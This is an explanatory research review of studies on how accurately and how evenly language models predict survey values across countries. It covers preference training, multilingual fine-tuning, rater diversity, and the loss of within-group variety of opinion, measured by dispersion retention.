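Expanding the query made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, predict different groups' values much less evenly. Its coefficient of variation rose from 0.0446 to 0.0716, and its accuracy became more closely tied to national income. For example, when predicting how much Mexicans trust people of another nationality, the model put most of its probability on "trust somewhat" if it was given no added answers. Adding answers chosen by word overlap moved the prediction closer to the real Mexican shares, but using answers chosen with the expanded query moved it back.

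Jian and colleagues suggest that the expansion reintroduces the model's assumptions. If the model writes about trust in foreigners from a typically American point of view, for instance, the search will favour questions that fit that view. The added answers are still real Mexican answers, so the assumptions can only affect which questions the search selects. This makes the explanation plausible but incomplete. The other eight models all became more even with expanded queries than without added answers. For GLM-4-9B, the expanded query gave the highest accuracy of any method, 0.774.

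### The need for survey data

The model doesn't retain the added answers, so users must supply the group's answers to related questions every time. The remedy therefore can't help with a country that no survey has covered. It is suited to designing a new question for an existing survey, or to studying a country where an earlier survey wave included a similar question.

Even there, the gains may be smaller than in the experiment. The added answers and the correct answers came from the same respondents, and some groups had as few as 11 members. If a group happened to include unusually religious people, the added answers would reveal this, and the model's score would improve because of a quirk of the sample that might not recur in a new survey with different respondents.

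A fair test would also show how much the language model contributes. If a group's answers about trust in people of another religion are available, copying them may accurately predict its trust in people of another nationality, so the test would compare the model's accuracy with that of copying.

### Further training on text in six languages

If a model predicts a country's values badly because it was trained on too little text in the country's language, training it on more should help. Jian and colleagues tested this with the Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Turkish versions of SambaLingo, a set of public models that other researchers had made by training Llama-2-7B further on a mixture of English and one other language. To keep the comparison fair, the SambaLingo models and the original Llama-2-7B had the same additional training in following instructions.

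Average accuracy rose for all six languages, though accuracy did not rise for all 12 countries tested. The Arabic version's accuracy rose by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt but fell by 1.2% for Jordan. The average gain for Arabic-speaking countries was about 1.6%. These are percentages of the starting score, so a 1.6% gain would raise an accuracy of 0.800 to only 0.813.

All the Arabic-speaking countries shared one model and one body of text, so differences in the amount of Arabic training can't explain why predictions improved for Morocco and got worse for Jordan. Jian and colleagues suggest that the text may have covered some countries and subjects better than others. Most formal Arabic writing isn't specific to one country, and a model trained on more of it may learn the language without learning how Jordanians differ from Moroccans. Predictions also improved much more on some survey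 questions than on others, and they got worse on some questions even in languages that improved on average.

The coefficient of variation after this training was 0.0426. Jian and colleagues don't give a starting figure for the same 12 countries, so it's unclear how much evenness changed, if at all. They conclude from the unequal gains that adding a language isn't enough to make predictions equally good for the people who speak it.

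### Preference training on human and AI judgments

A common method of preference training is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a response $y_w$ that a rater preferred and a response $y_l$ that the rater rejected, it minimizes

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. The penalty falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

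Jian and colleagues applied DPO to five models. They also tried a method in which the model writes 16 responses to each prompt and learns from a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses as raters would. For each method they used two sets of judgments, one from people and one from a GPT model.

The table shows the three models whose scores before this training appear in the study of 59 countries. Each entry is the accuracy, with the coefficient of variation in brackets.

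| Model | Before | DPO, human judgments | DPO, AI judgments | Reward model, human judgments | Reward model, AI judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 (0.036) | 0.579 (0.041) | 0.558 (0.037) | 0.533 (0.052) | 0.533 (0.042) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 (0.045) | 0.514 (0.064) | 0.511 (0.065) | 0.529 (0.048) | 0.520 (0.044) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 (0.053) | 0.512 (0.068) | 0.502 (0.069) | 0.511 (0.050) | 0.502 (0.053) |

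Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, and evenness improved in only two, both times slightly. Jian and colleagues found no systematic gain in accuracy or evenness across the five models, and the result was the same on the second survey. Human judgments reduced accuracy less than AI judgments did in most comparisons, but their advantage in evenness was less consistent.

An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, although it improved the models' abilities in several languages.

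The choice of judgments may partly explain the poor results. The human judgments in the experiment by Jian and colleagues came from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to make chatbots helpful and harmless. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's 169,352 comparisons are all in English and come from only 115 people. These people were not recruited to represent the world, so the results don't rule out that judgments from many countries would work better.

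### Judgments from people in many countries

The PRISM dataset was an early attempt to collect such judgments. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers talked with language models and rated the responses. They came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), but only the British and American samples match the census. Many countries have too few raters to train a separate model for each. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer preference dataset, counts nine PRISM raters from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe.

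*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM judgments from seven countries with more than 20 raters each. The researchers started from two existing reward models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3, and trained a separate copy on each country's judgments. They then tested how often each copy preferred the same response as other raters from that country. Guessing would match the raters' choice half the time.

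| Country | OpenAssistant before (%) | OpenAssistant after (%) | Tülu 3 before (%) | Tülu 3 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
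| Coefficient of variation | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.079 |

The gap between the best- and worst-predicted countries fell from 12.4 to 6.0 points for OpenAssistant but hardly changed for Tülu 3. Mexico's starting score is 51.64% with both reward models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, but Tülu 3's gap doesn't shrink even when Mexico is excluded. The test used only 15% of each country's raters, so some scores may depend on a few people.

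Oh and colleagues also developed a method that trains only on the judgments the original reward model gets wrong. Each of these judgments has the weight

$$W = e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the original model's scores for the response that the rater preferred and the one that the rater rejected. If the rejected response scored 2 points higher and $\beta$ is 1, the weight is 0.14. This limits the influence of mistakes and extreme opinions, but it also gives little weight to the judgments on which a country differs most from the original model. With OpenAssistant, the tuned version raised average accuracy to 63.4%, from 62.1% with ordinary training, but its coefficient of variation was higher, at 0.043.

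They then tested this method on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, using the reward for each answer to predict how popular it was. This test is the closest to predicting values from a survey. Before training, the four countries tested scored between 82.1 and 84.0 out of 100. After training, Chile, Mexico and Canada scored about 92, but Australia fell to 81.8. The average rose by 6.7 points, but the nearly even scores became uneven, with the coefficient of variation rising from 0.008 to 0.051. The researchers had left out New Zealand and Israel because their method had done worse than ordinary training there, so the average gain may overstate the method's benefit.

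### Who the raters are, and what they can choose from

A small but more balanced group of raters can change a model. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, drew 145 PRISM raters by a lottery designed to match American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on this panel's judgments and another on the judgments of all 1,394 usable raters. GPT-5.2 then compared the two copies' responses against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had written and voted on. The copy trained on the panel's judgments won 61.8% of the comparisons, despite being trained on about a tenth of the data.

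Only 56 of the 145 panel members were from the United States, so matching American demographics evidently helped even though many raters were foreign. But the researchers did not measure gaps between groups, and a model can follow the principles of Americans as a whole without serving each group equally well.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, did compare groups after ordinary DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a newer dataset. They measured how much more probability a small Llama model gave to the responses people preferred than to those they rejected. In both datasets, the education groups with the fewest judgments tended to score below average. Each dataset had 425 test examples, so the smallest groups had few. The scores also describe the model only after training, so DPO may have widened the gap or merely failed to close it.

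Recruiting more varied raters won't help much if all the responses they can choose from express similar values. A religious rater choosing among four secular responses can't reveal a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People within each country differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular responses, and in whether they preferred responses that stressed security or self-expression. The English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

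Zhang and colleagues propose instructing one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets of four with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using prompts from PRISM. Models trained on the original PRISM responses beat their untrained versions only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so this shows that models can learn different values from such data, but not that they learn each country's values equally well.

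Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset covers Brazil and India better than PRISM does, but it includes no country in Africa or the Middle East, where Jian and colleagues found some of the least accurate predictions.

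Researchers have begun to train a separate model on each country's judgments from this dataset. *PALMs* (2026) uses 192,696 pairs of responses for India and 92,000 to 98,000 each for Brazil, France and Italy. One of its tests has 459 questions for Italy but 59 for India, so a difference between the two countries' scores could come from the questions rather than the models.

None of these experiments trained a single model on judgments from many countries and then compared its accuracy in predicting each country's survey answers, so it is still unknown whether broader preference data would narrow the gaps that Jian and colleagues measured. Even with better recruitment, it might not, because these datasets record which chatbot responses people like. Someone in Cairo may prefer the same clear, polite response as someone in Berlin while disagreeing with them about religion, trust and divorce.

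## Higher accuracy with less variety of opinion

A remedy can make a model's predictions more accurate, or more evenly accurate across groups, without reproducing the disagreement within each group. Ziaei (2026) trained a large model on World Values Survey answers in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* and raised its accuracy on new questions from 49.7% to 57.9%. But its predictions for people in the same country varied only about half as much as their real answers, and for Nigerians 11% as much.

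### Dispersion retention

Ziaei measures variety with dispersion retention, the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}.$$

The measure is 1 if the predictions are as spread out as the real answers, 0 if the model predicts the same answer for everyone, and above 1 if the predictions vary more than the real answers. Suppose eight of ten people answer 1 on a four-step scale and the other two answer 4. The standard deviation of their answers is 1.2, and three sets of predictions compare as follows.

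| Predictions | Accuracy | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 80% | 0 |
| 4 for one person who really answered 4, and 1 for the rest | 90% | 0.75 |
| 4 for one person who really answered 1, and 1 for the rest | 70% | 0.75 |

The second and third sets keep the same spread, but only the second assigns the minority view to someone who holds it. Dispersion retention therefore has to be interpreted alongside accuracy.

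### Training on answers from 12 countries

Ziaei tested 11 off-the-shelf models and five models trained on survey answers on 10,000 respondent-question pairs. The respondents came from five WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and seven non-WEIRD countries. A persona of about 60 words described each respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and involvement in community life, and how traditional their values were.

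The most accurate model was a version of Tülu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ziaei trained it further with DPO on answers to 15 questions. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer that someone else gave to the same question.

This training lowered dispersion retention from 0.64 to 0.50, meaning the predictions had half the standard deviation of the real responses and a quarter of the variance. The predictions still moved closer to the real response distributions overall, with the average Wasserstein distance falling from 0.69 to 0.55. The training therefore made the centre of the predictions more accurate while narrowing their spread.

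The accuracy of 57.9% falls between the accuracies of two simple rules. Always choosing a question's most common answer is right 52.6% of the time, and choosing the most common answer in each country is right 63.2% of the time. Both rules have the advantage of using the test answers, but the second shows that a predictor can beat every model in the study without representing any disagreement within a country.

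The six test questions gave very different results for the trained Tülu model.

| Question | Accuracy (%) | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 88.0 | 0.23 |
| Whether men make better political leaders | 39.5 | 0.77 |
| Confidence in churches, mosques or temples | 49.2 | 0.97 |
| Confidence in the government | 42.1 | 0.47 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 52.3 | 0.53 |
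| Whether a man may beat his wife | 79.0 | 0.00 |

The loss on the family question does little harm, because nearly everyone agrees that family is very important. The average covers only six questions, so replacing one or two could change it considerably. The personas also partly revealed the answers to the questions on political leaders and homosexuality, since the survey's index of self-expression values includes both. Without those two questions, training still raised accuracy from 58.7% to 64.2% and lowered retention from 0.50 to 0.43.

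### Nigeria and the United States

| Country | Accuracy (%) | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5 | 0.87 |
| Australia | 57.5 | 0.79 |
| United States | 53.1 | 0.73 |
| Germany | 56.9 | 0.71 |
| Netherlands | 58.9 | 0.70 |
| China | 53.9 | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1 | 0.55 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9 | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9 | 0.11 |

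The trained model is 7.8 points more accurate for Nigerians than for Americans, but its predictions keep 11% of the spread of opinion among Nigerians and 73% of the spread among Americans. By accuracy alone, the model serves Americans worse. If further training raised accuracy for Americans to 60.9%, the Value Inequity Index for the two countries would be a perfect 0, even if the predictions for Nigerians remained almost identical to one another.

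A survey designer who relied on these predictions could therefore interview too few people. The number of interviews needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance of the answers. On a question where the predictions have 11% of the spread of the real answers, they have only 1.2% of the variance, so the designer would interview 12 people when 1,000 were needed. With 73% of the spread, the designer would interview about 530.

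Britain leads partly because its survey left out the question on wife-beating, for which the model's retention was zero in every other country. Counting a zero for Britain on that question would lower its score to about 0.73, but the gap between the WEIRD countries and the others would remain large.

### Where the gap opened

Tülu's makers released a version of the model after each stage of training, which let Ziaei trace the loss of variety. The base model they started from had learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trained it on examples of requests and good responses.

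| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Retention, WEIRD countries | Retention, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version after survey fine-tuning | 57.9 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model had no gap between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. Instruction tuning created a gap of 0.38, and the later stages of Tülu's own training barely changed it. Survey fine-tuning then widened the gap from 0.37 to 0.43, removing about a third of the remaining spread for non-WEIRD countries and an eighth for WEIRD countries.

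The loss of real variety is smaller than the total decline from the base model. The base model's predictions varied more than people's answers do, and its average error was larger than that of any later version, so some of the variation was probably noise. It was also given a different prompt format, because it couldn't follow a chat prompt.

All the prompts were in English, although many of the respondents answered in other languages. Using English might make predictions for Ethiopians or Indonesians more uniform, but it can't explain the gap by itself, since the base model also received English prompts.

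Every other model that had gone through such training also kept more of the spread for WEIRD countries, by 0.20 to 0.43, except Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Qwen's gap was at most 0.08, and it disappeared when Ziaei trained the model directly on respondents' answers, which left retention at 0.68 for both groups. After DPO on survey answers, Qwen kept nearly as much of the spread for non-WEIRD countries (0.59) as for WEIRD ones (0.65), but its predictions for non-WEIRD countries were much further from the real answers, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.85 compared with 0.54.

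The examples used in instruction tuning may determine how much variety survives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. They compared versions of Olmo 3, another family of open models. Instruction tuning on reasoning examples from just two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety. A version trained on examples from more sources lost 38% in instruction tuning and another 23% in preference training. The study measured written responses rather than survey answers and didn't compare countries, so it can't explain why Nigerians lost more variety than Americans.

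### One answer for 1,544 people

Question 189 of the World Values Survey asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained Tülu model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked. This was correct for 79% of them, but the average answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. A charity that used these predictions to decide where to campaign against domestic violence would conclude that nobody in these countries tolerates it.

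GPT-4o also had zero spread on this question, without any survey training. Ziaei suggests that models learn the socially acceptable answer and that preference training reinforces it. A simpler explanation also fits the Tülu result. Since 79% of the respondents answered 1, a model optimized for accuracy would predict 1 for nearly everyone.

A study of Singapore gives some support to the first explanation. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate each of 2,012 World Values Survey respondents 30 times. The model averaged 1.00 on both wife-beating and falsely claiming government benefits, while the respondents' averages were 1.30 and 2.51. On divorce, however, the model was much more permissive than Singaporeans, averaging above 6 against their 4.14. This looks more like a consistent set of norms than a habit of choosing the most common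 answer, though the averages can't prove it.

Survey fine-tuning doesn't always produce this uniformity. DPO on the same survey questions raised Qwen's accuracy on question 189 from 18.5% to 62.8%, while its dispersion retention fell from 1.20 to 1.02. Much of the variety before training was of little use, since most of its answers were wrong.

### Flattened identity groups

Older chatbots that had not been fine-tuned on surveys also understated the variety within groups when they answered in free text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024, *Large language models that replace human participants*) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans. They studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 responses per question from each model and from the people in each group. One question asked what it is like to be, for instance, a woman in American society,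 and others asked about political issues such as immigration.

The researchers measured variety in wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. On almost every measure, every model's responses varied less than those of real members of the group. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions. When asked to write as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns. Real participants also wrote about using several sets of pronouns and about disputes over who counts as non-binary.

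The models could also misrepresent what members of a group typically think. The researchers asked other participants to answer as if they belonged to a group they weren't in, then checked whether the models' responses were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. This is probably because much of the web text that mentions an identity is written by people who don't share it. Prompting with a typical name instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought responses closer to what Black participants wrote, but did not remove the problem.

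One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without moralizing responses, yet it also understated the variety of opinion within groups. Training a model to avoid offensive answers therefore can't be the only cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training penalty, which they say favors the most likely text. They don't extend this claim to survey fine-tuning, which trains models on data that records who holds each opinion.

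### Whether missing information explains the lost variety

People with the same persona can disagree, and Ziaei argues that a model given only the persona must therefore vary less than people do. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is their persona, the variance of the answers has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)].$$

The first part comes from differences between personas' average answers, and the second from disagreement among people who share a persona. A model that predicts each persona's average reproduces only the first part. Ziaei estimated from the survey that such a model would have a dispersion retention of about 0.31.

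The trained Tülu model doesn't fit this prediction well. Its retention was roughly twice the estimate or more in the five WEIRD countries, but it fell below the estimate in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, where the estimates were 0.33, 0.38 and 0.31. Ziaei concludes that for these three countries the model discards variety that the personas could support.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the model was choosing one answer for each person rather than predicting an average. The two kinds of prediction can give very different results, for example in a population with two equally common personas where everyone answers either 1 or 4.

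| Share answering 1, first and second persona | Retention when predicting averages | Retention when predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.35 | 0.00 |

In the first row, a small difference between the personas changes the most common answer, so the predictions vary as much as the people do. The personas in the second row differ more but share the same most common answer, so the predictions don't vary at all. A model that always chooses the most likely answer can therefore lose most of the variety in opinion in countries where one view dominates, even if it uses all the information in the persona.

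The country results partly fit this account. Across the 12 countries, dispersion retention tended to be lower where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −0.55 (calculated from the table above). Kenya is the clearest exception, since both were low there.

### Training that kept the variety

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real share of the group giving each answer. Drawing answers at random from a perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the group's full spread of opinion, while always taking its top answer removes that spread. Ziaei wrongly assumes in a formal argument that cross-entropy forces a model to predict an average, which a penalty on squared error would do. Ziaei's main tests used the top answer, whereas Suh and colleagues trained on full response distributions and scored all the answer probabilities.

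Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether ordinary cross-entropy training on individuals' answers preserves variety. They trained four Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on the World Values Survey and two American surveys. Their measure is the probability that two independently chosen answers are the same:

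$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If human answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, their $C$ is the sum of the squared shares, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. A model that puts everything on one answer has a $C$ of 1. Dividing the model's $C$ by the human $C$ gives a ratio of 2.17. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the human ones, and a higher ratio means that they vary too little.

| Model | Ratio before training (World Values Survey) | Ratio after training |
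|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.02 | 1.01 |

With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1. On one American survey, the ratio for Qwen 3.5 2B started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 before returning to about 1. Full training also brought the predicted shares much closer to the real ones, so the models didn't gain variety just by adding noise.

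Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between a model's $C$ and the human $C$ can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and predicted shares. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. Cross-entropy training reduces this divergence, so a model that predicts the human shares accurately must also have nearly the same variety of opinion as the human answers.

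These results show that survey fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's predictions uniform, but they don't directly contradict Ziaei's. The held-out data came from new respondents, while Ziaei tested new questions, which are harder to predict. The ratios are also medians over thousands of combinations of question and group, so predictions for some countries could still be too uniform.

The Tülu model had a different training objective, DPO, whose penalty can favour far less variety than people have. Suppose that in 60% of the pairs comparing answers A and B for a persona, A is the preferred one. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The DPO penalty is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by

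$$1.5^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength setting in the DPO formula. Ziaei set it to 0.05, so the factor is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A modest majority for A thus becomes near-certainty. Real training stops well before this point, and Ziaei didn't measure the model's probabilities directly. But more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because the objective itself favours the uniform answer.

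### Attempts to restore the lost spread

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of answer more random, barely increased the variety of predictions. At a temperature of 0 a model always gives its top answer, and at 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the answers. Moving from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the trained Tülu model's predictions and raised its dispersion retention from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei did not test higher temperatures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did with GPT-4. At 1.4 it produced nonsense, but its responses still varied less in meaning than people's.

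Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, didn't restore the spread of opinion either. When Ziaei rewarded Qwen for matching individual answers, its accuracy and retention barely changed. A second reward, based on how popular an answer was in the respondent's country, raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but cut retention from 0.73 to 0.21.

The second reward favours always giving the most common answer, although it was meant to teach the model the distribution of opinion. It gives 1 point for the most common answer and proportionally less for the others. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that always gives the most common answer earns 1 point each time, while one that answers in those proportions averages 0.77.

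Ziaei also replaced a random 5% of the Tülu model's predictions with those of a Qwen model that had no survey training. On the 8,005 pairs set aside for this test, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. For Nigeria, retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Since Qwen was right only 39% of the time, some of the added variety was probably noise.

Nearly all of a model's apparent variety can be noise. In Wang's simulation of the European Social Survey, Qwen2.5-7B's answers had about 60% of the spread of human answers. Repeated runs showed that 95% of the model's variance within countries was random, so it mostly didn't reflect differences between people.

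Stretching the predictions to match the human spread wouldn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* offers a partly encouraging result.

This 2026 study found that the outcomes models predicted were more varied and less varied in broadly the same income groups as in the human data, but rescaling the predictions did not recover the true amount of variation. In Ziaei's results, the spread of the Nigerian predictions would have to increase about ninefold to match the human data, and that of the Dutch predictions by less than half. The predictions on wife-beating did not vary at all, so rescaling could not correct them.

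Predictions varied more when Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer for a persona and then drew an answer at random from those probabilities. On a sample of 2,130 pairs, dispersion retention on the wife-beating question rose from 0 to 1.02, and the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57. The gap between WEIRD and other countries almost disappeared, with retention at 1.32 and 1.35. But both values are well above 1, which means the predictions varied more than real answers did. On the importance of family, they varied twice as much.

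Accuracy also fell, from 51.2% to 39.5%, but some loss is unavoidable with this method. If a group's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, always choosing the top answer is right 60% of the time. Drawing answers at random in those proportions is right only 46% of the time, even though this represents the group perfectly. Ziaei tried the method only with GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether the method would restore the variety that the trained Tülu model lost.
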